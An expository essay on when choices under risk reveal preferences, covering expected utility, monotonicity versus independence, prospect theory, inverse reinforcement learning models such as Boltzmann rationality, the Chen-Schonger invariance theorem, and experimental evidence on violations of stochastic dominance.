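# Whether Choices under Risk Reveal Preferences, and What This Means for Learning Human Values from Behaviour

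## What it means to infer preferences from choices with uncertain results

Preference inference means working out what people want from what they choose. Economists use it to value goods and policies, and computer scientists use it to build systems that act on a person's behalf. It is simplest when people get exactly what they pick, as with an apple from a bowl. But people often choose without knowing what they will get, as when a patient picks a treatment that may fail or a citizen casts one vote among thousands. The person then chooses an act but cares about its results, which also depend on chance or other people.

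A hypothetical town of several thousand voters holds a referendum on a new tax to pay for a homeless shelter. If the tax is rejected, there will be no shelter. One resident votes for the tax, although she would reject it if the decision were hers alone, since it would cost her €500 and she does not care about the shelter that much. What should an observer who sees only her ballot conclude about her preferences?

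Her vote for A does not show that she wants A to win. Her vote changes the result only if the other votes split evenly. Suppose she thinks the chance of that is one in a thousand. If a win for B is worth €500 to her, a vote for B is worth 50 cents on average. If she values the sense of having stood up for the homeless at €1, that is enough to make her vote for A. If she were deciding alone, she would have to give up the full €500 for a similar feeling. *The Booth and Consequences*, an article in the magazine Reason, makes the general point that a voter chooses which candidate to vote for, not which one wins, and that she gives up only the value of the other candidate's victory multiplied by the chance that her vote decides it. Feddersen, Gailmard and Sandroni (2009) argue in *Moral Bias in Large Elections* that large elections may therefore lean towards whichever option voters think is morally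 better. In *Voting Expressively*, Borah (2019) traces such votes to how people assess risky social prospects when they want to see their own choices as moral.

Her vote could have other explanations. She may wrongly believe that the tax exempts her, or she may have ticked the wrong box. We can't tell from the ballot alone which explanation is right, so any conclusion about what she wants depends on an assumption about how her wants affect her vote.

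Economists have long tried to do without such assumptions. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference in terms of choice, without reference to mental states, an approach that became known as revealed preference. In its simplest form, X is at least as good as Y for a person if the person ever chooses X from a set that also contains Y. Someone who picks X when Y is available must then never pick Y and reject X when both are available. Even this modest requirement has counterexamples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a guest who stays for tea when the alternative is going home, but goes home when the host offers a choice of tea or cocaine, presumably because the offer of cocaine changes the guest's opinion of the host.

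The resident also seems to break the requirement if her vote is treated as a choice of A over B, since she chooses B over A when alone. But at the polls she chose between two marks on a ballot, and to infer her preference about the shelter, the observer needs to know what she believed each mark would do. Critics of revealed preference make this objection, that choices reflect beliefs as well as preferences. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, replies that it does not make the project incoherent or unmotivated. Whoever is right about what preferences are, the observer still has the practical difficulty of working out what she believed. People also have preferences between options they cannot choose between, such as which prize to win in a raffle, and the resident's preference between A and B is of that kind on polling day.

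### Lotteries, expected utility and two conditions on preference

An *outcome* is what finally happens, described without reference to the act or the odds that led to it. For example, "the tax passes" is an outcome, but "the tax passes and I voted for it" is not, because it includes the act. The restriction matters because an observer who could include the act in the outcome could make any choice look like the pursuit of the best outcome, and so would learn nothing about whether the voter wants the tax to pass.

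A *lottery* is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. For example, someone might choose between €70 for sure and a gamble that pays €100 with probability 80% and otherwise nothing. The sure €70 is also a lottery, with only one outcome.

*Expected utility* is the rule that gives each outcome a number, its utility, and values a lottery by averaging those numbers, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the choice is between €70 for sure and a gamble with an 80% chance of €100 and a 20% chance of nothing. If nothing has utility 0 and €100 has utility 1, the gamble is worth 0.8. Someone for whom €70 has utility 0.85 takes the sure money, although the gamble pays €80 on average. Such a person is risk-averse, which is consistent with expected utility.

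Expected utility theory constrains how choices fit together through *independence*, the condition that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery never changes which of them a person prefers. Suppose a person prefers a sure €70 to an 80% chance of €100, but now gets to play only with probability one quarter and otherwise receives nothing. The options become a 25% chance of €70 and a 20% chance of €100, and independence requires the person to prefer the 25% chance. Many people find it natural to switch, taking the €70 when it is certain and the chance of €100 when both prizes are unlikely. No utility function can fit both choices. If €0 has utility 0 and €100 has utility 1, the first choice requires the utility of €70 to be above 0.8, while the second requires it to be below 0.8.

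*Monotonicity* is a much weaker condition than independence. It requires that a lottery become better for a person when probability moves from one outcome to another that the person ranks higher. Decision theorists also call this respect for first-order stochastic dominance. For example, if the chance of €100 in the gamble rises from 80% to 90% and the chance of nothing falls from 20% to 10%, the gamble must improve. Independence implies monotonicity. Both versions of the gamble contain the same lottery with probability 90%, and the remaining 10% yields €100 in one version and nothing in the other, so the comparison depends only on whether the person prefers €100 to nothing.

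The converse does not hold, as *probability weighting* shows. Probability weighting means treating a stated probability as if it were larger or smaller when valuing a lottery. Suppose a person treats 20% as 0.25, 25% as 0.30, 80% as 0.60 and 90% as 0.70, leaves 0 and 1 unchanged, and, to keep the sums easy, has utility equal to money. *Rank-dependent utility*, which the economist John Quiggin first proposed in 1982, allows such weighting but keeps monotonicity. It does this by weighting the chance of getting *at least* a given outcome, then multiplying that weight by the increase in utility from the next-worse outcome.

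| Lottery | Average payout | Rank-dependent value |
|---|---|---|
| €70 for sure | 70 | 70 |
| 80% chance of €100 | 80 | 0.60 × 100 = 60 |
| 25% chance of €70 | 17.5 | 0.30 × 70 = 21 |
| 20% chance of €100 | 20 | 0.25 × 100 = 25 |
| 80% chance of €100, 10% chance of €70 | 87 | 0.70 × 70 + 0.60 × 30 = 67 |

This person chooses the sure €70 over the gamble, then the 20% chance over the 25% chance, which violates independence. Their preferences still satisfy monotonicity. In the last row, ten percentage points of probability in the original gamble move from €0 to €70, and the value rises from 60 to 67. It must rise because the weight on "at least €70" increases and no other weight decreases. The same holds for any weighting that increases with probability.

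Many people violate independence in a case that the French economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. They prefer 1 million dollars for sure to a lottery with a 10% chance of 5 million, an 89% chance of 1 million and a 1% chance of nothing, but they also prefer a 10% chance of 5 million to an 11% chance of 1 million. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) cites an experiment from 1974 in which 17 of 29 subjects chose this way. This is a problem for anyone who must assume independence to infer preferences from behaviour.

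Inferring a resident's preference from her vote in the referendum requires only monotonicity. If she switches her ballot from A to B, she moves one thousandth of probability from "the tax passes" to "the tax fails" and changes nothing else. A person who ranks B above A and respects monotonicity votes for B, however small that probability is and however she distorts probabilities. In *Social preferences or sacred values?*, Chen and Schonger (2022) treat this condition, also called first-order stochastic dominance, as the central assumption of the standard consequentialist approach to choice under uncertainty, in which people care about acts only for their consequences. The resident with the warm feeling violates it, so her vote suggests the opposite of her actual preference between the outcomes.

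### Inverse reinforcement learning

Computer scientists encountered the same problem with behaviour that runs over many steps. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour, given a model of how behaviour follows from reward. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) describes IRL as roughly the counterpart of revealed preference.

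A driver crossing a city illustrates the basic terms. The *state* is the stretch of road she is on, and the *actions* are the turns she can take at the end of it. Each action leads to a next state, sometimes with certainty and sometimes only with a probability, as when a bridge may be up. A *reward* function gives each step a number for how much she likes it, such as a penalty for minutes and fuel. The *return* is the sum of the rewards along a whole trip, often with later rewards discounted. A *policy* is her rule for acting, which gives an action or a probability for each action in every state. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for a good policy given a known reward, whereas inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer the reward from her trips. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) set out this task.

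An observer cannot determine the reward from her trips alone. If she always takes the first of three turnings, the observer cannot learn from her behaviour how she ranks the other two. The observer also needs a behavioural model, a rule that links reward to action. Skalse and Abate name three such models as the most common.

*Optimality* is the assumption that her policy achieves the highest expected return of any policy. It rules out slips, so if a driver misses her exit, we would have to conclude that she likes the detour at least as much as taking the exit.

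*Boltzmann rationality* is a model of choice that allows for mistakes. The probability that a person chooses an option rises exponentially with its value. The probability of action *a* in state *s* is proportional to exp(β*Q*(*s*,*a*)), where *Q* is the expected return from taking that action now and acting optimally afterwards. The parameter β sets how reliably the person chooses the better action. When β is zero, they choose at random, and as β grows, their choices approach optimality. When β is 1 and two actions differ in value by 1, they choose the better one about 73% of the time.

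*Causal entropy maximisation* gives similar choice probabilities from a different assumption. It assumes that the person maximises expected return plus a bonus for randomising, measured by entropy, which is higher the more evenly she spreads probability over her actions. "Causal" means that the measure depends only on what she knows when she acts. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the bonus lets the algorithm treat poor actions as random mistakes. In a one-off choice, the probabilities are the same as in the Boltzmann model. Over a sequence of choices, the two models differ because the entropy-maximiser also counts the bonus she will get from randomising later.

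Lazzati and Metelli (2024) stress in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* that all three, in their standard form, assume a risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average return and not its spread. For a single choice, this assumption is less restrictive than it sounds, because the reward function can account for ordinary risk aversion. If €70 has a reward of 0.85 and €100 a reward of 1, the sure €70 again has a higher average reward than the gamble. But averages obey independence, so no rewards for the money can make both choices in the table's reversal optimal. Under a Boltzmann model, one of them would have to be an error.

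Preferences are also harder to infer from a sequence of choices, because earlier earnings can affect how much risk a person takes. Lazzati and Metelli imagine someone who can take a safe €50 or a risky action that pays either €150 or nothing. They expect most people to take the risk if they have already earned €1,000 and to take the €50 if they have earned nothing. If rewards are just added up across steps, the same action is best in both cases, unless the analyst includes past earnings in the state. Lazzati and Metelli prove that when actions have certain results, risk attitude has no effect on which policies are optimal.

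Researchers still build on these models when they try to teach machines what people value. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning*, infer how much weight simulated agents give to values such as efficiency and sustainability, and assume that each agent maximises expected accumulated reward. In their illustration, a quick route through the city scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, and a slower highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability gets a total of −5.6 for the city route and −5.4 for the highway, so she takes the highway. Someone who saw only that she chose the slower road could easily conclude, wrongly, that she does not care about time.

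In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that people already know what they like. Their example is a film recommender whose user is still finding out which films they like. If the observer can assume only that the user's average shortfall against the best choice shrinks to zero over time, it can learn which choice is best but has no general guarantee of learning how much the user likes the others. If the user instead settles into Boltzmann-rational choice, the observer can recover the rewards, once their overall level and β are fixed. This is possible because how often the user mistakenly picks the second-best film shows how close it is to the best, provided that the mistakes follow the Boltzmann pattern.

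That proviso and the resident's ballot suggest that the observer should first check whether monotonicity holds for the choices in question, because an IRL algorithm that represents only taxes and shelters will infer from her vote that she wants the tax, and more ballots of the same kind will only raise the probability it assigns to that conclusion. Next, the observer has to separate how much she values each outcome, how she feels about risk, what she believes, and how often she makes mistakes. Only then is it worth fitting a model, which must be tested on choices that weren't used to fit it. Even a model that predicts all the resident's votes may not settle whether someone acting for her should build the shelter.

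## The condition under which a risky choice reveals a preference

Suppose a library gives one reader a say in its next purchase. She writes "novel" or "atlas" on a slip, and the librarian rolls a twenty-sided die. If it lands on 20, the library buys the book she wrote down. Otherwise it buys a cookbook, whatever she wrote. She writes "atlas". Does she want the atlas more than the novel?

Call the novel A, the atlas B and the cookbook Z. Let *p* be the *implementation probability*, the chance that her choice takes effect, which is 5% here. The novel slip gives her A with probability *p* and otherwise Z, and the atlas slip gives her B with probability *p* and otherwise Z. Swapping the atlas slip for the novel slip moves probability *p* from B to A and changes nothing else. So if she ranks A above B and satisfies monotonicity, the novel slip is better for her at every *p* above zero. She asked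 for the atlas, so if she picked the slip she prefers, she must rank the atlas at least as high as the novel. At *p* = 0 the two slips are the same lottery, so we can't infer her ranking of the two books from her choice.

This argument doesn't assume the independence axiom. The reader may treat a 5% chance as if it were 20%, or she may hate uncertainty, but both slips carry the same 5% chance and the same uncertainty.

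Z can also be a lottery. If the library would otherwise draw another reader's slip, the reader might get the novel or the atlas anyway, but her slip still moves probability *p* between A and B and changes nothing else. Two-candidate elections have this form, because either candidate may win when a single vote makes no difference.

### The invariance theorem

Chen and Schonger (2022), in *Supplementary Materials for Social preferences or sacred values?*, prove a result that covers every value of *p* at once. Write ≽ for "is at least as good as, for this person". The theorem says that if

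*p*A + (1 − *p*)Z ≽ *p*B + (1 − *p*)Z

holds for one *p* above zero, it holds for every *p* above zero. That includes *p* = 1, where the person's choice settles the matter.

The theorem needs three axioms. The first is that the person has a complete and transitive ranking of lotteries. The other two concern dominance. One lottery dominates another if, for every outcome, it is at most as likely to give a result no better than that outcome. It strictly dominates if, for at least one outcome, it is less likely to do so. Under the weak axiom, the person ranks a dominating lottery at least as high as the one it dominates, and under the strict axiom, the person ranks a strictly dominating lottery higher.

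To prove this, suppose the person finds A-or-Z at least as good as B-or-Z at some *p*. If she ranked B above A, B-or-Z would strictly dominate A-or-Z, and by the strict axiom she would prefer it, which contradicts the supposition. So she ranks A at least as high as B. Then A-or-Z dominates B-or-Z at any other *p* too, and by the weak axiom she finds it at least as good there.

The first step is the inference from the library slip. The second step makes the theorem testable, because it implies that changing *p* won't reverse a person's choice. If a reader strictly prefers the atlas slip at 5% and the novel slip at 100%, either she violates an axiom or she cares about something besides which book the library buys. Chen and Schonger ran such tests with charitable gifts, and people gave more when their decision was less likely to count.

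Suppose a donor who maximises expected utility has €20 and gives away *d*, and her decision takes effect with probability *p*. Her expected utility is *p* × *u*(20 − *d*, *d*) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(Z), where *u* depends on what she keeps and what the charity gets, and Z is the outcome if her decision doesn't take effect. Only the first term depends on *d*, so lowering *p* shrinks the expected gain and loss from giving another euro in the same proportion, and the best gift stays the same. Chen and Schonger did not want their test to rely on expected utility, because people often violate it. A gift that changed with *p* could then have meant either that the donor cared about more than consequences or only that she had violated expected utility.

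People who care about *ex ante fairness*, meaning how chances are shared before a draw, can satisfy the strict axiom but violate the weak one. For example, a mother with one toy and two children may not mind which child gets it, but prefer tossing a coin to handing it to either. Since the two outcomes tie, no lottery between them strictly dominates another, so she satisfies the strict axiom trivially. She violates the weak axiom, which would make her indifferent between all such lotteries. If she could name a child to get the toy with probability one half, with the younger getting it otherwise, she would strictly prefer to name the elder, because that gives both children an equal chance. An observer could correctly conclude that she ranks "the elder gets it" at least as high as "the younger gets it", but not that she favours the elder. Chen and Schonger show that the strict axiom implies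 the weak one if preferences are continuous, so that they don't jump when probabilities change slightly, and if the person strictly prefers at least one outcome to another.

Dominance here depends on the person's own ranking of outcomes. Textbooks often define it by money, so that a lottery dominates if it gives a better chance of reaching every sum, but this definition fails when people care about what others get. Suppose an employee deciding for herself and a colleague prefers both of them getting €10 to getting €12 herself while the colleague gets €30. If she picks the act that might lead to the equal split, she turns down money for both of them but still respects monotonicity. To tell whether she violates it, an observer must first find out how she ranks the outcomes, for example by letting her choose between them at *p* = 1.

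A choice that stays the same as *p* changes doesn't prove that someone cares only about outcomes. Chen and Schonger also consider a person who puts duty first and looks at consequences only to break ties. If she thinks it is her duty to ask for the atlas, she will ask for it at every *p*. The observer can predict her choice but still doesn't know whether she would be pleased if the library bought the novel without consulting her.

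### Which theories satisfy the condition

Expected utility and rank-dependent utility both satisfy monotonicity. To these Chen and Schonger add *cumulative prospect theory*, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992. It treats results as gains or losses from a reference point and applies rank-dependent weights to gains and losses separately. A person can make both of Allais's choices under this theory, so it violates independence, but it satisfies monotonicity.

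Monotonicity and independence differ only when there are at least three outcomes. With two, lotteries differ only in the chance of the better outcome, and Chen and Schonger prove that anyone who satisfies their axioms then also satisfies independence. So in a referendum where people care only about whether the tax passes, assuming monotonicity is no weaker than assuming independence.

Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 version of prospect theory can violate monotonicity because it weights the probability of each outcome separately. Suppose a person's utility equals money, and she gives a 10% chance a weight of 0.15 and a 20% chance a weight of 0.25. She compares a 20% chance of €100 with a lottery that has a 10% chance of €100 and a 10% chance of €99. With these weights, the first option is worth 25 and the second 29.85, so she prefers the second, even though it has the same total chance of winning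 and half of that chance pays €1 less.

| Lottery | Separate weights | Rank-dependent weights |
|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of €100 | 0.25 × 100 = 25 | 0.25 × 100 = 25 |
| 10% chance of €100, 10% chance of €99 | 0.15 × 100 + 0.15 × 99 = 29.85 | 0.25 × 99 + 0.15 × 1 = 24.90 |

With separate weights, she chooses the second lottery, even though its only difference from the first is a 10% chance of €99 in place of a 10% chance of €100. An observer who assumed monotonicity would conclude that she likes €99 at least as much as €100. Kahneman and Tversky dealt with the obvious cases by adding an editing stage, in which people discard options they can see are dominated. On their account, whether a person's choice respects monotonicity can therefore depend on whether she notices the dominance.

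In the library example, the choice between slips still reveals whether the person prefers the novel or the atlas, even if they weight each probability separately. The novel and the atlas each have a single 5% chance, which gets the same weight on either slip, as does the cookbook's 95% chance. The choice can fail to reveal the preference when Z overlaps with A or B, as it does in an election.

### Paying for one choice drawn at random

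Experimenters who ask a subject many questions often pay for only one answer, drawn at random at the end. With ten questions, each answer has an implementation probability of one tenth, and Z is whatever the subject would get from the other nine. If she changes one answer from A to B, she moves one tenth of probability from A to B. So if she satisfies monotonicity, she does best by answering every question truthfully. Economists call a payment rule with this property *incentive compatible*.

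In *Incentives in Experiments*, Azrieli, Chambers and Healy (2018) show that if experimenters assume only a version of monotonicity, paying for one randomly drawn question is essentially the only incentive-compatible rule. Under this version, a subject must prefer one set of answers to another if it gives her something at least as good whichever question the experimenter draws, and something better for at least one question. She doesn't need to know the odds of the draw. Paying for every answer can fail, because a subject who has already chosen an umbrella in the first question may choose a hat in the second even though she likes umbrellas more.

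If we place no restriction on how subjects rank lotteries, only an experiment with a single question is incentive compatible. Suppose a subject likes tea more than coffee or juice but enjoys not knowing which drink she will get. The experimenter asks her to choose between tea and coffee, then between tea and juice. Truthful answers would get her tea for certain, so she answers "tea" and then "juice". The experimenter then wrongly records that she prefers juice to tea.

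Charles Holt pointed out in 1986 that when the prizes are themselves gambles, monotonicity over final outcomes isn't enough to ensure truthful answers. The person from the previous section prefers €70 for sure to an 80% chance of €100, but prefers a 20% chance of €100 to a 25% chance of €70. Suppose an experimenter asks her to choose between the sure €70 and the 80% chance of €100, and will pay for that question with probability one quarter and otherwise give her nothing. If she works out her overall chances, she sees a 25% chance of €70 and a 20% chance of €100, and picks the gamble. The experimenter wrongly concludes that she would turn down a sure €70 for it. She would answer truthfully if she thought about each question in isolation, but if she works out her overall chances, truthful answers require independence.

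The same caution applies outside the laboratory. If a voter cares about how many people sleep on the street, then "the tax passes" is a lottery, since the shelter it would fund may or may not work. If she violates independence, she could vote one way when her vote is unlikely to count and the other way when she decides alone, without violating monotonicity over the final results. The inference is safe only if A and B leave nothing she cares about uncertain.

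Chen and Schonger raise another worry about random payment. If people have duties as well as preferences over results, a low chance of payment lowers the expected cost of generosity without weakening the duty. Experiments that pay for one decision in many will therefore overstate how generous people are, and Chen and Schonger argue that raising the stakes won't remove the bias.

### What the choice leaves open

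The reader's slip doesn't show how *much* she prefers the atlas. She would hand in the same slip whether she had wanted an atlas for years or only slightly preferred it. Changing *p* doesn't help, because according to the theorem she will give the same answer at any *p*.

The inference can also fail if the slips differ in more than A and B. Suppose the library buys the novel with a 30% chance if she requests it, but the atlas with a 40% chance. If she asks for the atlas, she may like the novel more but prefer the better odds. Under expected utility, with the cookbook's utility set to zero, she asks for the atlas whenever it is worth more than three quarters as much to her as the novel. If she instead asks for the novel despite the worse odds, and we assume she likes the atlas more than the cookbook, monotonicity implies that she ranks the novel above the atlas. The relevant odds are the ones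 she believes, so the same problem arises if the actual odds are equal but she suspects the librarian of ignoring requests for atlases.

Finally, the conclusion that B ranks "at least as high" as A depends on her being able to compare them. If she can't, her choice shows only that she doesn't rank A above B. Incomplete preferences also make monotonicity more controversial. Suppose someone can't rank two careers, even with €1 added to either one. A coin toss decides which career goes in which of two envelopes, and the second envelope also contains €1. Both envelopes offer the same chances of each career, so dominance favours the one with the extra euro. Yet however the coin lands, she can't rank the career with the euro above the other. In a jointly written paper, Gustafsson defends dominance in such cases against the rival principle that she may take either envelope.

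### Redescribing the outcomes

The resident in the referendum votes for a tax that she would rather see fail, which seems to violate monotonicity. Someone might object that she also cares how she votes. There are then four outcomes, because the tax can pass or fail whichever way she votes. If the tax failing is worth €500 to her and having voted for it is worth €1, the four outcomes have the following values.

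| | Tax passes | Tax fails |
|---|---|---|
| She voted for it | €1 | €501 |
| She voted against it | €0 | €500 |

Voting for the tax guarantees her at least €1, while voting against it slightly raises her chance of getting at least €500. Neither lottery dominates the other, so she no longer violates monotonicity, whichever way she votes. But now we can't infer from her vote whether she wants the tax to pass.

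Philosophers have used the same move to defend other axioms. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, discuss its use on Allais's choices. A person who turns down a sure million and wins nothing will feel regret, whereas someone who wins nothing in a lottery that usually pays nothing will feel much less. If "nothing, with regret" is a different outcome from "nothing", the two choices no longer conflict. Baccelli and Mongin quote Howard Raiffa's 1968 complaint that under this strategy "no longer is zero the same as zero". They also quote Amos Tversky, who wrote in 1975 that without constraints on interpreting consequences, the theory becomes empty; no pattern of behaviour could then violate it.

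John Broome called attention to this problem in *Weighing Goods* (1991). *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou 2018) reconstructs his discussion. In Broome's example, Maurice prefers staying home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying home. Maurice says his preferences aren't circular, because staying home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering but respectable when the alternative is Rome. Broome proposes treating outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Alternatively, we could distinguish outcomes as finely as we like but require people to be indifferent between them unless there is a rational ground for a preference.

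Both versions require a judgement about which preferences are rational in themselves. Broome thinks this is a serious difficulty for followers of David Hume who hold that preferences can be irrational only in combination. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), he describes a requirement that even they accept. If you prefer the result of one action to the result of another, and have no intrinsic preference between the actions, it is irrational to prefer the second action. This requirement does not apply to the resident, because she has an intrinsic preference between the two votes.

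Broome's proposal would stop an observer from explaining a vote by the colour of the ballot paper. But I don't expect it to justify the inference from the resident's vote, because it seems rational to care about standing up for the homeless.

Broome wants to know whether she is rational, but the observer wants to know whether she would like the tax to pass. To learn this, the observer has to leave the act out of the description of the outcome, even when she can reasonably care about the act.

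James Dreier objected to Broome in 1996 that we can often invent a preference that would make someone's choices rational even though the person doesn't have it. A resident who ticked the wrong box would look just like one who wanted to stand up for the homeless. Dreier would ask people whether they care about the distinction. Baccelli and Mongin think this can work in simple cases, such as the guest who goes home once the host offers cocaine as well as tea, but they doubt that someone making Allais's choices could say whether "nothing, with regret" is a separate outcome for them.

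Baccelli and Mongin therefore want the redescription worked out as a theory, not just given a plausible label, and they try this for Allais's choices. A person who minimises her greatest possible regret faces the same possible regrets in both choices, so she doesn't switch as Allais's subjects do. A theory of disappointment, in which people compare what they got with what the same lottery might have paid, produces the switch but violates the principle the redescription was supposed to save. In a blog post replying to them, Wolfgang Schwarz suggests keeping the simple expected utility rule and constraining the utility function instead.

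Chen and Schonger's model of mixed motives shows how such a constraint can make the resident's ballot informative again. Utility in the model depends on the act as well as the outcome, but the simplest version adds the two parts together, so the value of the act is the same at every *p*. The resident then votes for the tax when 500 × *p* is less than 1, that is, when her chance of deciding the result is below 1 in 500, and against it when her chance is higher. A person with this kind of utility can switch at most once as *p* rises, so someone who voted for the tax at 1 in 1,000, against it at 1 in 10 and for it again when deciding alone would refute the model.

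If she switches, her vote at the higher *p* matches her preference about the tax, because only the value of the outcome grows with *p*. This inference works even though she violates monotonicity, but it requires that the value she places on the vote itself not depend on the result. That condition fails if she also enjoys having backed the winning side, and the switch could then come from that enjoyment instead.

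## Whether people meet the condition when only their own money is at stake

The resident's vote is hard to interpret partly because she cares about the act of voting as well as the result. Experimenters can remove that complication by having people choose between gambles in which only they can win money. Almost everyone prefers more money to less, so experimenters don't need to find out how each person ranks the outcomes. Anyone who picks a gamble with a lower chance of reaching some sum than the alternative, and no higher chance of reaching any other, therefore violates monotonicity, however much they dislike risk.

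Experimenters look for such violations in two main ways. They can offer people a pair of gambles, one of which dominates the other, and count how many pick the worse one. Or they can give each person a budget to spread over securities that pay out in different states (results of a random draw) and check whether they could have afforded something better. A pair can be designed to expose a particular weakness, so we can't infer from a high failure rate on one pair how often people go wrong elsewhere. Budgets give a broader sample of choices, though all of one kind.

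### Gambles that hide the better option

In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), Tversky and Kahneman asked 88 people to choose between two boxes of marbles. The colour of a randomly drawn marble determines how much the person wins or loses.

| Colour | Chance | Worse box | Better box |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 90% | $0 | $0 |
| Red | 6% | win $45 | win $45 |
| Green | 1% | win $30 | win $45 |
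| Blue | 1% | lose $15 | lose $10 |
| Yellow | 2% | lose $15 | lose $15 |

Everyone chose the better box, which paid at least as much for every colour. Tversky and Kahneman then merged the colours that paid the same within a box. The worse box then offered a 6% chance of winning $45, a 1% chance of winning $30 and a 3% chance of losing $15. The better box offered a 7% chance of winning $45, a 1% chance of losing $10 and a 2% chance of losing $15. Of the 124 people who saw this version, 58% chose the worse box, although they knew that one in ten of them would play for real.

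After merging, the worse box has two ways to win and one way to lose, while the better box has one way to win and two ways to lose. People who weight each small probability separately, as in the 1979 version of prospect theory, may also give more total weight to separate 6% and 1% chances of winning than to a single 7% chance.

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum devised a way to produce such pairs. It starts with twenty lottery tickets, of which eighteen pay £96 and two pay £12. Raising one of the £12 prizes to £14 makes a better gamble, and lowering one of the £96 prizes to £90 instead makes a worse one. Quispe-Torreblanca, Stewart and Birnbaum (2025), in *Surprisingly robust violations of stochastic dominance despite splitting training*, offered the two new gambles to people online, and 68% chose the worse one. Only 18% did when the display matched up the tickets as follows.

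| Tickets | Better gamble | Worse gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | £96 | £96 |
| 1 | £96 | £90 |
| 1 | £14 | £12 |
| 1 | £12 | £12 |

A person will choose the better gamble if she likes a gamble more whenever one of its prizes rises, has transitive preferences, and treats two 5% chances of £12 as equivalent to one 10% chance. Most people chose the better gamble when they only had to notice that some prizes were higher, so those who choose the worse one seem to be failing to treat the split and combined chances as equivalent. In Birnbaum's model, people give weight to each *branch* of a gamble, meaning each prize listed with its probability, and splitting a branch increases its total weight. This favours the worse gamble, which splits its high prizes into two branches, £96 and £90, while the better gamble splits its low ones.

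Rank-dependent utility and cumulative prospect theory can't explain this, because both satisfy monotonicity. An observer using either theory would have to treat a choice that 68% of people made as an error.

People can also end up with a worse gamble by making two decisions, neither of which looks wrong on its own. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two decisions at once. In one, 84% took a sure gain of $240 over a 25% chance of winning $1,000. In the other, 87% took a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. Together these choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The combination of the two options most people turned down dominates this, with a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750.

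### Spreading a budget over several states

In a budget experiment, a security pays one token if a particular state occurs and nothing otherwise. Williams (2023), in *Violations of first-order stochastic dominance*, gives an example with two equally likely states, whose securities cost 0.4 and 0.6. Suppose a person with 12 to spend buys 7.5 units of the cheaper security and 15 of the more expensive one. If she swapped the quantities, she would have the same chances of the same payouts for 10.5, and could spend the remaining 1.5 on more of either security. So she has violated monotonicity, whatever her attitude to risk.

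Williams proves that, when there are two states, another affordable choice dominates a person's choice exactly when she buys less of the security that is either cheaper and no less likely to pay, or likelier to pay and no more expensive. If the security that pays in the likelier state costs more, no way of spending the whole budget violates monotonicity.

In *Ever Since Allais*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025) gave 168 students at two Californian universities 50 budgets each, with three equally likely states and varying prices, and paid them for one round drawn at random. They measured how far each student's choices fell short of three increasingly strict requirements, without assuming any particular formula for utility.

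Their measure is the largest share of the budget at which all of a student's choices fit a utility function of the required kind. A score of 0.9 means that, under some such function, each choice was at least as good as anything that cost 90% of the budget or less. The student may have wasted up to a tenth of the money.

| Requirement | Median score | Students scoring above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering: a complete and transitive ranking in which more is better | 0.968 | 63.1% |
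| Ordering and monotonicity | 0.898 | 28.0% |
| Expected utility | 0.874 | 16.1% |

No student satisfied monotonicity perfectly. On average, students fell short of ordering and monotonicity together by 12.5% of the budget. Expected utility also requires independence, which added only 2.3 percentage points to the average shortfall. The shortfall from ordering and monotonicity was larger than the extra shortfall from independence for 143 of the 168 students (85%), and independence added nothing for 65. The medians suggest that monotonicity accounted for more of the shortfall than ordering did.

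A small gap for independence would be weak evidence that people satisfy independence if any choices that satisfy monotonicity had to come close to expected utility. Dembo and colleagues checked this by simulating students who chose at random among options consistent with monotonicity. Only about 20% of the simulated students scored above 0.9 for expected utility, so the test could have detected violations of independence. With two states instead of three, more than 80% scored above 0.9, which is one reason to prefer three states.

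A few bad choices can pull down a student's whole score, so the 12.5% doesn't measure what a typical choice wasted. Dembo and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on random halves of each student's data and got nearly the same result. Students' beliefs are harder to rule out as an explanation. When the states are equally likely, monotonicity requires a student to treat them alike, so anyone who suspected that the computer favoured one state would appear to violate it. The instructions told students that the states were equally likely, but the choices alone can't show whether they believed it.

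### Theories that relax only independence

Since Allais, most economists seeking a more realistic theory than expected utility have weakened independence but kept ordering and monotonicity, as in rank-dependent utility. Any such theory that includes expected utility as a special case must have a score between those in the last two rows of the table. The students' choices fell short of expected utility by 14.8% on average, and these theories could account for at most 2.3 percentage points of that shortfall. Dembo and colleagues also cite an analysis of the same data in which expected utility captured 85.1% of the predictable variation in choices and competing theories captured 85.2%.

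When expected utility fits someone's choices badly, an observer shouldn't assume that adding probability weighting will give a better account of their preferences. The estimated weighting function may instead reflect violations of monotonicity, and the observer would then report an attitude to risk that the person doesn't have.

Every state had a one-in-three chance, so the result is weaker evidence about gambles with very small probabilities, where Allais-type choices are most common. In two-state experiments with equally likely states, Dembo and colleagues found the same pattern for 89% of 956 people. But among 46 people who faced unequal odds, departures from independence were about as large as the other departures. Polisson, Quah and Renou (2017), in *Revealed preferences over risk and uncertainty*, analysed an earlier two-state experiment that included unequal odds. When they counted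 choices as consistent with a theory if people wasted no more than a tenth of their budget, rank-dependent utility could explain many of the people whom expected utility could not.

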